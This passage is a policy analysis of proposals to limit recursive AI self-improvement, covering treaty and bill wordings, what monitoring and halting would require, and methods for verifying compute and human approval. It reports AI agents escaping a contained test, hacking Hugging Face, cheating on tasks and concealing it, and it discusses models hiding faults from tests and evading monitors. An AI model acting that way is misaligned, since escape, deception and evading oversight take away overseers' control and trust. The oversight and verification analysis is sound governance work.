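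A general halt to AI progress would also stop self-improvement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out a draft agreement for such a halt. The institute expects AI far more capable than people to be catastrophic unless researchers first learn to control its aims. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Its stated aim is to stop AI progress before anyone builds a system that could automate AI research.

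These limits are low enough to outlaw a repeat of the training run for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations. People could keep using existing models. Miotti had already proposed a worldwide ceiling on compute in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). But a ceiling alone would not stop an agent from improving itself by rewriting the software around its model, which requires no training run. Better algorithms also get more out of the same compute. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, then after three years a run of 10^24 operations would achieve as much as one of 8 × 10^24 would today, twice what DeepSeek-R1 took. Scher and colleagues therefore also restrict research on algorithms, by people as well as by machines.

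The last kind of limit is one that officials can choose whether to impose. The news site Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. This appears to be the draft that three House members announced in November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

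A big advantage of a cap on growth is that nobody has to determine whether the research was fully automated, because a laboratory whose models improved too fast would break the limit whoever had done the work. But officials would need an agreed measure of capability, and existing measures of acceleration give quite different results depending on which models and subjects they include. Timing is also a problem, because most of the bill's measures would start 18 months after it became law. If Congress had passed it in December 2026, they would begin in the middle of 2028. OpenAI predicted in June that recursive self-improvement would arrive by March 2028, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic ramp up AI warnings as competition heats up*.

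Two hypothetical laboratories illustrate how much these wordings differ. Both train models with more than 10^24 operations. In laboratory A, AI agents do all the research, and a tested switch can stop them. In laboratory B, agents do nearly all the research, but a researcher makes a real decision about each training run.

| Proposal | Laboratory A: full automation with a working switch | Laboratory B: people approve each run |
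|---|---|---|
| Rome clause | Allowed, if the laboratory can also monitor the agents | Allowed, because the research is not fully automated |
| Beijing statement | Forbidden, because no person assists | Allowed, if approving runs counts as assistance |
| AI Safety Connect | Limited until it can be done safely | Depends on the threshold governments choose |
| Scher and colleagues | Forbidden | Forbidden |
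| SAFE AI Act draft | Allowed, unless officials cap growth and the laboratory exceeds the cap | The same |

The arithmetic on approvals in the previous section showed that laboratory B could be nearly as fast as laboratory A. Someone worried mainly about speed should therefore prefer a limit on compute or growth, while the Beijing wording might be enough for someone who mainly wants a person to be able to refuse.

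### What "monitor" and "halt" would have to mean

The Rome participants defined neither word, and both have an easy meaning and a hard one.

Monitoring could mean only keeping a log of what the agents do, which any competent laboratory can manage, and a log that nobody reads would arguably satisfy the clause. To help anyone decide whether to stop, monitoring would have to show what the agents were doing and whether the model they were building had dangerous abilities or aims that the previous one lacked. Aims are the hardest of these to identify, because developers don't write a model's behaviour line by line. Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice or how it would act in situations unlike its training.

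Monitoring would also have to be quick. If machines did research 100 times faster than people, reviewers who were a week behind would notice a problem only after the agents had done work that would have taken people nearly two years. Only software could keep up, so the laboratory would end up using AI models to monitor other AI models, and someone would then have to check the monitors. A monitor from the same line of models may share the fault it is meant to detect, while an older, better-understood monitor may be too weak to follow what the newer agents are doing. Outside reviews in 2026 found gaps in the monitoring that AI companies already had in place.

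An owner can halt AI agents by cutting the power to a data centre, but only if it knows where the agents are running. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a contained test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, the agents organised themselves to cheat on their assigned tasks and concealed what they were doing. A switch that reaches only the company's own machines would not be enough to halt agents in a case like that.

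After stopping the agents, the laboratory would also still have the new model's weights and whatever methods the agents had discovered, so it could start again from the same point the next morning. A halt meant to last would need rules about what happens to the weights and methods.

The exact words of the clause create further gaps:

- It requires "the means" to halt and nothing more. A developer that watched a dangerous model emerge and carried on would still comply, because it could have stopped. The words "if needed" don't help, since the clause gives nobody the job of deciding when a halt is needed.
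- An organisation "initiates" the process once. If its monitoring was adequate on the first day and hopeless six months later, it has arguably kept its side of the rule. Governments are in a different position, because permitting is continuous, and a government that knew the monitoring had failed would be in breach from then on.

The Rome clause also does not say who decides whether self-improvement is monitored. A government that must not permit unmonitored self-improvement presumably has to form some view of the monitoring, but it could do so by accepting a letter from the developer, which would let the developer satisfy the clause by its own declaration.

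Two other provisions in the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's text could have closed part of this gap, but the participants tied neither to the self-improvement clause. They wanted developers to publish the principles that guide their models and to be "held responsible and liable" for whether the models follow them. They also listed external evaluations among the mechanisms for a general slowdown.

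Anthropic wrote in its June paper that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". The Rome clause specifies none of these. A treaty version would need at least a measurable trigger, a time limit for all agents to stop after a halt is ordered, and an outside body with the right to order a halt as a drill.

### The argument for a limit

The people who want a limit don't all argue in the same way, but most of their reasoning fits four premises.

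1. Automated research would move faster than people can oversee it.
2. Faults in one model would pass into the models it builds.
3. Restraint has to begin before AI research is fully automated.
4. No company can hold back for long by itself.

If all four are true, governments should agree on a shared limit, and soon. Each has a serious objection.

#### Speed and oversight

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that self-improvement "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". He wrote that the acceleration had already begun that summer. The AI Safety Connect statement similarly says that governments respond to AI more slowly than it advances and would fall further behind.

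One reply is that research can't speed up much, because experiments need chips and time. Anthropic acknowledges that the limiting factor could be chip production, the electricity grid or the connections between computers. In that case, the people overseeing the research might easily keep up.

This is a good objection to forecasts of explosive progress, but a weaker one to the premise itself, because research could level off at a pace well above what oversight can match. If shortages of chips held a laboratory to ten times its old pace, and outside evaluators needed three months to examine a model, the laboratory would get through two and a half years' worth of research, at the old pace, during each examination.

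Human review is also one of the bottlenecks, as Anthropic found with its code. A company under pressure to go faster will look for bottlenecks to remove, and human checks are among the easiest to remove. Part of the added speed would therefore come from reducing oversight.

#### Faults that pass from model to model

A model that does AI research would train its successor on data it wrote, choose how to score that successor and design the tests the successor must pass. A fault in the first model could affect all three. According to Anthropic, the rare misalignment in present models (behaviour contrary to the developers' intentions) "could compound as the models build their successors" until people lose control of them.

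Whether misbehavior compounds over successive generations of models depends on how much each generation adds or removes. If a model misbehaves in one task out of 1,000 and each generation misbehaves 1.5 times as often as the one before, the tenth successor misbehaves in about 58 tasks out of 1,000. If checks between generations instead remove a third of the faults each time, the tenth successor misbehaves in about one task out of 58,000. The actual change per generation is unknown because no laboratory has run the full self-improvement loop, and it would be hard to measure if models learned to hide their faults from the tests.

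Those who think the factor could be below one can argue that strict limits on automated research would also slow the safety work that automated researchers could do. Anthropic suggests that sufficiently aligned models might "discover and implement novel solutions that we have not yet reached". The Claude agents that outperformed two human researchers are already a small example, since they were working on a safety problem.

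But those agents had a numerical score to improve, and much of safety research has no such score. A laboratory that can't distinguish a sound safety argument from one that is merely persuasive would be relying on the models' honesty, which the research is supposed to establish. A compromise would allow automated safety research on existing models but restrict the use of its results in training new ones. That restriction would be difficult to maintain, since a technique that makes models follow instructions more reliably also makes them better products.

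Amodei wants to keep the safety research and slow the rest. He argues that a pause made little sense when campaigners first proposed one in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He calls present models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and says an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk. Scher and colleagues also want time for safety research but think it may take decades. The two sides disagree mainly about how hard the problem is, and there isn't yet much evidence to settle that question.

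#### Acting before the threshold

If fully automated AI research might escape control, a rule that takes effect only after such research begins could come too late. Scher and colleagues also argue for starting early because any agreement becomes harder to monitor as the number of chips grows and they spread to more places. Their paper cites independent experts whose median dates for the automation of AI research ranged from 2028 to 2033.

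Nobody can identify the point at which AI research becomes fully automated, because human involvement declines gradually. The World Economic Forum (2025) described red lines for AI as "specific boundaries", with unauthorised self-replication as one example. An investigator can date an act of self-replication, but "fully automated recursive self-improvement" is much less specific. An early rule against it might hamper harmless work or be too vague to enforce.

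Some critics doubt that the threshold is near. Daily Sabah's June article reported that these critics saw the companies' warnings as "fear-mongering", or as a calculated way to win over investors. That motive is plausible, but the warnings could still be true. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* noted that Anthropic was "short on specifics" about the global coordination it had in mind.

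Laws often set exact limits on dangers that increase gradually. Drivers and police need a numerical speed limit, even though a car doesn't suddenly become unsafe at one kilometre per hour above it. For AI, the limit could be set on a quantity that inspectors can measure, such as training compute, or it could come from the companies' own safety policies, as the AI Safety Connect signatories suggest. A compute threshold of 10^24 operations would cover models like DeepSeek-R1 that are nowhere near able to automate research. Scher and colleagues accept this because nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous. Company thresholds address the concern more directly, but companies wrote them and can rewrite them. The vagueness of the Rome and September texts is a real defect, but it is only a weak reason to wait rather than draft a better threshold.

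#### Rivals who do not sign

Martin, a former US Treasury official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI see themselves in a kind of prisoner's dilemma. In this problem from game theory, each side would rather both slowed down than both raced, but does best by racing while the other slows and worst by slowing while the other races. Neither can safely slow down without some assurance about the other, so both race.

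Anthropic makes the same argument about itself, saying that it could pause at once but that this "would change who the front-runner is" and not much more. Both companies also faced financial pressure, since they were preparing to go public, and AI stocks fell in the week their leaders called for restraint. The companies also cannot simply agree among themselves to slow down. Amodei notes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

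The usual objection to a limit is that it gives an advantage to whoever refuses it. In 2025, Scher and colleagues roughly estimated how long it would take others to catch up. If the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody else did, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. On these estimates, a limit gains about as much time as the participants' lead over the most advanced developer outside it, and after that it restrains only the participants.

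That is a strong objection to a limit in one country, at least as a permanent solution. How strong it is against an international limit depends on which countries stay out and what penalties they face. Scher and colleagues would start with the United States and China and use sanctions and chip export controls against countries that stay out. Aguirre would have countries exclude non-compliant companies from their markets, which a country with a large market could do without waiting for a treaty. Another possibility is a conditional promise, where each party stops only when it can verify that the others have stopped. This removes the advantage of cheating if the verification works. But at the UN in September, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre's account, and a limit that the United States refuses would leave out several of the leading developers.

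### Where the companies and their critics stand

Anthropic's position in June was that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development. It expected to use that option itself if other developers at or near the frontier did the same "in a verifiable manner". Amodei went further in September, writing that self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". The essay then proposes three steps:

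1. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

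Amodei says that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Under the typology above, the second step is closest to the SAFE AI Act's cap on growth. None of the three steps forbids automated self-improvement, though the phrase "if at all" leaves room for a ban.

Martin reported that leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with Amodei within 24 hours. This was a change of tone for OpenAI, which in June had treated recursive self-improvement as a goal, according to Daily Sabah. According to the summary in OECD's *Warnings of AI Recursive Self-Improvement and Calls for Caution* (2026), by September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was urging the industry to slow down until it had robust safety standards. Martin suspects that the companies prefer slowing down to pausing partly out of fatalism, believing that somebody will eventually build the technology if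 it is possible.

The laws a company lobbies for may be better evidence of what it wants than what it agrees to in public. In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), officials could stop a company from releasing or using a model only when they could show a foreseeable and imminent risk that it would kill or badly hurt more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion worth of damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Self-improvement could lead to the last of these, but officials would have to show that the danger was imminent, which is almost the opposite of limiting self-improvement until someone shows that it is safe.

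Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that Anthropic's draft bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in Congress, and might even make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. An Anthropic spokesperson had described the draft's contents as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", and said the company had been pressing federal and state lawmakers to adopt them since June.

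The sharpest criticism came on 18 November, shortly before Anthropic's shares went on sale. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) publicised a statement calling on people to curb the company's political influence and "reject its reckless bid for technological dominance". The signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the historian Rutger Bregman, co-founders of xAI and Hugging Face, and several Nobel laureates. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, accused Anthropic's executives of having "two faces", warning the public about self-improvement while telling investors that it was a competitive advantage. The institute also alleged that Anthropic had dropped earlier promises to pause unsafe development and removed "key tripwires" for self-improvement from its safety policy.

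Anthropic's own documents confirm that it uses Claude to speed up its research and expects the effect to grow. But Aguirre cites no survey for the claim, in the same release, that "most experts" expect self-improvement to end human control. The nearest figure in Scher and colleagues' paper is from 2023, when 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that outperforms people at everything. That is a substantial share but not a majority, and the respondents were answering a different question.

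Anthropic defended its bill a month before this statement, so it wasn't replying to it. Amodei does respond to the general charge in his September essay. He argues that declining to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, that building it too fast would be reckless, and that Anthropic has looked for "a middle way". This argument relies on the fourth premise, and if that premise is true, a company can consistently warn about a race while taking part in it. The critics' best response is that Anthropic helps set the pace, so it can't treat the speed of the race as something only its rivals decide. Aguirre wants Anthropic to stop pursuing self-improvement now and to lobby for a binding law that makes its competitors stop too. Amodei has asked governments to require the other frontier companies to admit embedded evaluators, which would regulate access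 to the laboratories but not self-improvement itself.

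## How a limit on self-improvement could be checked

AI data centres are hard to hide. The largest use as much electricity as a city and hold tens of thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies can make. A foreign government can photograph the buildings from orbit, estimate the power supply from the grid connection and cooling equipment, and track chip shipments through sales records. But these methods do not show whether a person or an AI agent designed the experiments running inside.

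A rule against fully automated research, in which no step needs a person, restricts who does the work. But verification researchers have mostly studied how to find out how much computing a developer has done, and on which models. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), for example, covers detecting unauthorised AI development and leaves detecting forbidden uses of AI to future work. Its examples of such uses include nuclear systems and "AI R&D research that could trigger uncontrolled AI development".

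### Why training compute is a weak test

Many proposals start by counting the operations in a training run. An operation is a single addition or multiplication, and the total is easy to estimate:

operations = chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds

Suppose a chip can do 10^15 operations per second and achieves 40% of that in practice. A run of 10^25 operations would take 5,000 of these chips about 58 days. Inspectors who knew the number of chips and the length of the run could check a developer's figure for total operations without seeing the model.

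Automated research consists largely of running existing models and many small experiments. The Claude agents that outperformed two human researchers on a safety problem used about $18,000 of compute, according to Anthropic. If a chip rents for $2.50 an hour, that is 7,200 chip-hours, or about 43 chips for a week. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) limits its methods to activities that use thousands of chips for several months. A company running thousands of projects the size of the Claude one would need a large data centre, which inspectors could see, but they might find no large training run in it.

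Developers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that the compute needed falls about sixfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from February 2026, quotes two lower estimates, a calculation of around threefold and a guess by Amodei of about fourfold. The table gives the compute needed to match a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today.

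| Efficiency gain per year | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Fourfold | 2.5 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |

At the sixfold rate, the run that used 5,000 chips for 58 days would need only about 140 of the same chips two years later, which would fit in a few server cabinets.

A threshold of 10^26 operations was already failing to cover frontier models in 2026. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had been trained with fewer operations, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, as saying that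 relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules, and that Anthropic had been recommending 10^25 since June. The lower threshold would help for a while, but efficiency gains would cancel the tenfold cut in about 15 months if efficiency rose sixfold a year, or about 25 months if it rose threefold.

In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that depend on monitoring compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that whether it is depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require. Anthropic's statement covered "most" of its models, so the strongest may have taken more than 10^26, and a compute threshold can still catch the largest runs. But the threshold would have to fall every year or so to keep catching the same abilities, and treaties are slow to amend.

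### Finding the chips

Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to check that a developer's declared computing is what the developer says it is, and that there is no undeclared computing in known or hidden data centres.

A chip registry would help with the second task. Manufacturers would report the serial number and buyer of each advanced chip, owners would report where it was, and inspectors would visit sites and count the chips. If the counts matched the reports, inspectors would know the most computing each site could do, but not what the owner was using it for. A state could also keep chips off the registry by smuggling them or reporting working ones as scrapped.

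Satellite images could help find a large site missing from the registry, but Baker and colleagues treat them only as a supplement to stronger methods. A small site in an ordinary office building would probably go undetected. The US think tank IFP recommended in August 2026 that American intelligence agencies develop their own ways to monitor compute abroad. They could do this without the other side's permission, but findings from secret sources are hard to show to a third party.

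Even a perfect count of compute would become less informative over time. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute grew 2.6-fold. The same amount of compute could therefore run nearly 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier.

### Recording and repeating the work

To learn what the chips are doing, inspectors would need records from the machines. Baker and colleagues describe three technical ways to get them:

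- Security features inside the chip could log traces of its activity for confidential analysis. This would give the clearest view of all, but a state would have to trust a rival's chip designers or find a way to check the design. Owners might also have to replace chips that lack secure versions of these features.
- A network tap is a device on the cables between chips that copies the data passing through. Inspectors would compare the copy with the work the developer had declared. Engineers could add some versions to existing data centres.
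- Power meters and similar sensors would give an estimate of how much computing took place. If the declared jobs added up to much less, the inspectors would ask about the rest.

Chips that train a large model together exchange data constantly, so inspectors who tapped the connections between them could probably tell a big training run from ordinary use of a model. Automated research would be much harder to recognise, because a model writing the next training program produces similar traffic to one fixing a customer's program. Inspectors would have to read what the models wrote to tell them apart.

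For this reason, some of the claims that engineers are learning to verify would not show that a limit on self-improvement was being kept. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives as one example the claim that a set of chips is only running models and not training them. Research agents could work at full speed on such chips. A more useful example is the claim that the model a company uses for its internal research is a particular one that has passed certain tests. Inspectors could then at least stop an untested successor from taking over the research. Amodo builds verification hardware, so it has a commercial interest in optimism, but it is building a pilot system on a rack of Nvidia chips.

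Inspectors could also repeat part of the declared work. During a training run, the developer regularly saves a copy of the model's weights, called a checkpoint. An inspector would load one of these on a computer that both sides trust, run the declared code on the declared data up to the next checkpoint, and compare the result with the checkpoint the developer saved.

Inspectors can check a training run by repeating a random sample of it. Suppose a run has 1,000 stretches between checkpoints and the developer has falsified 50 of them. Inspectors who repeat 50 stretches at random, using 5% of the run's computation, have about a 93% chance of hitting at least one false one. If the developer falsified only five, the chance drops to about 23%. Small differences in arithmetic between chips make it harder to compare the repeated results with the originals, and Baker and colleagues list testing for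 code and data designed to fool the comparison as an unsolved problem. Even a perfect match would confirm only what the chips computed, and inspectors still wouldn't know whether a person or an AI thought of the experiment.

#### Sorting research from other work

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every job on its chips, recording the chip-hours, code and data used and the person or account responsible. Staff and AI classifiers would then sort the jobs into categories such as serving customers, safety research and "capabilities" research, meaning anything that helps make models more able. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them.

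With reliable totals, governments could cap the share of compute that goes to capabilities research, whether people or machines do it. In their blog version, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", or runaway self-improvement, by a year. The date depends on their forecasts, but the cap is definite enough to audit.

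Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method is robust enough for a real slowdown, because companies would then have strong reasons to cheat. They might rent chips elsewhere or describe capabilities research as something else. Dean and Larsen argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. A data centre with 100,000 of the chips described above does about 1.3 × 10^27 operations a year, so an unexplained 6% would be enough for seven training runs of 10^25 operations each. Auditing at that accuracy might work well for a cap on total research but be far too loose for a ban on any single run.

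### Inspectors inside the laboratory

In the September essay, Amodei called embedded evaluators "the key step for *verifiability*" of any promise to slow down. They would examine safety practices, training methods and finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that bank regulators sometimes place among a bank's employees. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to take evaluators from several organisations, who would have access to its systems and data comparable to that of its own risk assessors.

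OpenAI's chief executive also proposed on-site inspectors to test the safety of the company's systems, according to Brakel. Brakel welcomed both offers but insisted that governments should not give the companies a "liability shield" in return. A full-time observer may well notice things that no sensor records, such as a reviewer approving changes too quickly to check them properly.

By November, evaluators had started work at Anthropic. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". Such limits go further than the September request that governments require access to laboratories, and would give the evaluators something specific to check.

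A company that admits evaluators voluntarily can narrow their access or end it, whereas a bank can't remove its supervisors. The company can also decide what the evaluators may publish, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment. An international inspector would need a right of entry that didn't depend on the company's consent.

Inspectors also need something to measure. Anthropic has proposed three figures:

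1. How much AI research and development AI does.
2. How well people oversee the company's agents.
3. How the company divides up its compute.

The share of a laboratory's work done by machines is the most relevant measure for a rule about automation, but also the hardest to define. A laboratory could count lines of code, working hours or decisions, and get very different answers. If machines did 95% of the tasks, people might still be making every important choice or doing only paperwork. The figure would be more useful for tracking one laboratory over time than for deciding whether it had broken a rule.

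The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found a similar gap in OpenAI's 2026 proposal for regulating frontier AI. The proposal explained how it would override other laws in much more detail than it described the measurement methods, the thresholds or the bodies that would do the assessments. The institute concluded that "most of what would make the regime function has yet to be built".

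#### Records of who approved what

An approval log is the most direct evidence about a human decision. In Dean and Larsen's scheme, the record of each research job names its owner, any agent that started it, and the jobs and agents that it started. An auditor could trace these links back from a training run to see whether a person or a machine started the chain.

The log would show that somebody approved a run, but not whether they understood it. Inspectors could look at how long each approval took, what the approver asked, and how often they refused. They could also plant flawed proposals, as airport security managers do with fake weapons. An approver who lets all of them through is not exercising control.

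#### Interviews and whistleblowers

A laboratory's employees know whether the approvals are genuine. Baker and colleagues therefore count interviews and whistleblower programmes as two of their six layers of verification, along with intelligence work and the three technical methods. A developer can fake a record more easily than it can get hundreds of employees to tell interviewers the same false story.

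Relying on employees to report violations works better when more of them know. If 200 employees knew about a violation and each independently had a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would do so is 98%. With ten employees, it is 18%. In practice the chances aren't independent, since a government that wanted to cheat would choose loyal people and threaten the rest. A limit on automated research is also harder to check this way, because there are fewer witnesses as machines do more of the work, and a fully automated laboratory would have the fewest.

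### Capability tests that trigger consultation

Governments could also agree to consult whenever an AI model reached a certain level of ability. The statement that the President of Finland published in September envisaged an institution that would convene states at such moments. Under a similar proposal from IFP, governments would set thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research, and a laboratory that crossed one would face incentives to move resources into safety work or wider use of existing models.

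In November, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI suggested pretraining perplexity as one possible measure. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and perplexity measures how well it does so. If the model gives probability *p* to the piece of text that actually comes next, its loss on that piece is −ln *p*, and perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss. A model that gave every correct piece a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and lower perplexity means better prediction. Pachocki wanted developers to agree on limits that they would not cross until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who thought this much better than a limit on compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration came from using compute more efficiently.

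Such a measure can detect a sudden change. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures OpenAI published for 13 models. The average loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. If a laboratory's loss fell like that without a matching increase in staff or chips, other governments would have good reason to ask whether AI was doing the research.

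However, Radar Digital reports that measures of the models' abilities did not accelerate as much. Pretraining loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for completing tasks. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. A developer that had reached its limit could put more effort into reinforcement learning, and Kaplan warned that this might create safety risks.

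A loss limit would also be open to manipulation. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a developer could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would presumably predict ordinary text badly, so it would appear weaker than it was. They still support perplexity limits as part of a wider scheme.

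In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", and treated loss as one possible aid. According to Radar Digital, Anthropic would test a finished model's abilities and whether it can evade monitoring, and would measure how much AI had contributed to its development. An advantage of capability tests is that inspectors need access only to the model, though they must make sure it is the same one the laboratory uses internally and not a weaker copy.

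### An agreement between two states

Suppose two rival states agree that a person must approve every training run above 10^25 operations. They have a registry of chips, and each may send inspectors to the other's data centres. A check on one run might go as follows.

1. The host state announces the run in advance, giving the site, the number of chips, the expected length and the name of the person who approved it.
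2. Inspectors visit the site, compare the chips with the registry, and read the power records for the period.
3. They choose a few stretches of the run at random and repeat them on a computer that both states guard.
4. They read the original proposal and the approver's notes, then interview the approver and some of the engineers in private.
5. They look for runs that nobody announced, by comparing the total power use at each site with the declared jobs.

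The first three steps concern the size of the run, which inspectors could establish fairly well at a declared site. The fourth concerns the human decision, for which the best evidence would be people's own accounts. But the approver could be sincere and still have relied entirely on an AI summary of the proposal.

A state could cheat by hiding a small data centre, renting chips in a third country, or labelling a training run as customer service. It could also train one model in several stages, each just below 10^25 operations, and call each stage a separate run. The agreement could prevent this last trick by counting all the compute that went into a model and its predecessors. Inspectors would then need records going back years, including those from companies that had sold or shared earlier versions.

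Some ways of avoiding the rule would be legal. A laboratory with better algorithms could train an equally capable model below the threshold without approval. AI agents could also do all the research between two large runs. Both states might comply fully while automating everything except a few human approvals each year.

#### What the inspectors would learn

The host could reasonably worry about almost everything the inspectors saw. The training code might reveal how to build a better model with fewer chips. A stolen copy of the weights would give a rival the model without the cost of training. The logs could contain customers' private data, and the list of sites would be useful to anyone planning a cyberattack or an air strike.

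Some of the work might be military. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* mentions a June 2026 report that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the US National Security Agency to conduct offensive cyber operations. No American government would let Chinese inspectors read the logs of that work. But if each side could exempt its military computing, the obvious place to do a forbidden run would be an exempt data centre.

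If inspectors took home a more efficient training method, the agreement could speed up the research it was meant to control. Engineers hope to avoid this by having a machine check each claim, so that inspectors learn only whether it is true. In the system Amodo describes, the parties agree on a narrow set of claims and keep model weights, training data and customer data to themselves. Inspectors would have to trust the machine, so both sides would need to examine its hardware and software before using it.

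The host could also refuse a request. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, inspectors can treat a refusal as a sign of a violation. They suggest that an AI agreement could make refusal itself a violation. That would work only if the agreement clearly defined what inspectors may ask for. Otherwise, a state could demand its rival's most valuable secrets and denounce any refusal as cheating.

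### What is ready and what isn't

Methods that rely on people are closest to being usable. Baker and colleagues think these methods could give some assurance with relatively little preparation, while the technical layers would probably be easy to evade until engineers solve many problems. The table shows the position at the end of 2026.

| Method | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Site visits and chip counts | Satellites, sales records, ordinary inspection | A registry that includes chips already sold |
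| Resident evaluators | Evaluators working at Anthropic | A legal right of entry, and equivalents in rival states |
| Logs of jobs and approvals | Software that any laboratory could install | Agreed categories and protection against false entries |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Long experience in other fields | Evidence of how well they work against a determined state |
| Capability tests | Many benchmarks and some shared loss figures | Comparable tests and an agreed trigger |
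| Network taps and power sensors | Small pilots | Devices that both sides have vetted, in large numbers |
| Repeating training samples | Small pilots | Shared trusted computers and tests for disguised data |
| Security features in chips | Basic versions, already common | Vetted open designs in the leading chips |

The last three rows are likely to take years. A new security feature has to be designed into chips and manufactured before any data centre can use it, and data centres would still be full of older chips. The existing pilots are also much smaller than real verification would require. According to Amodo, the start-up Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes the results, including failures. That is the right kind of test, but the site consists of a few racks of servers in a research cluster.

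IFP wants the US government and industry to form a consortium that would build more such test sites and eventually a fully verifiable data centre. It recommends starting before anyone has decided on a slowdown, because the equipment would take time to build and would have other uses. Brakel also wants countries to invest in hardware now, so that a later agreement could include both China and the United States.

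States in a hurry could make up for some of the missing technology by admitting more inspectors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often substitute for devices that don't exist yet. However, inspectors would see much more than they needed to. Two governments that trusted each other enough to accept this could probably start checking large training runs within months of an agreement, but they would still rely mainly on interviews and paperwork to establish that a person had made the decision.

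## What counts as AI involvement in a nuclear launch

Machines carry out many of the steps before and after an order to launch nuclear weapons, so a promise to keep them out of "the decision" could rule out many uses of machines or very few. The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly used the term "automated system" in its sentence on the final decision, but "artificial intelligence" in its call for a treaty. An automated system can be as simple as a switch on a timer, whereas artificial intelligence now usually means machine learning, which is software that learns from data.

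### From sensor to missile

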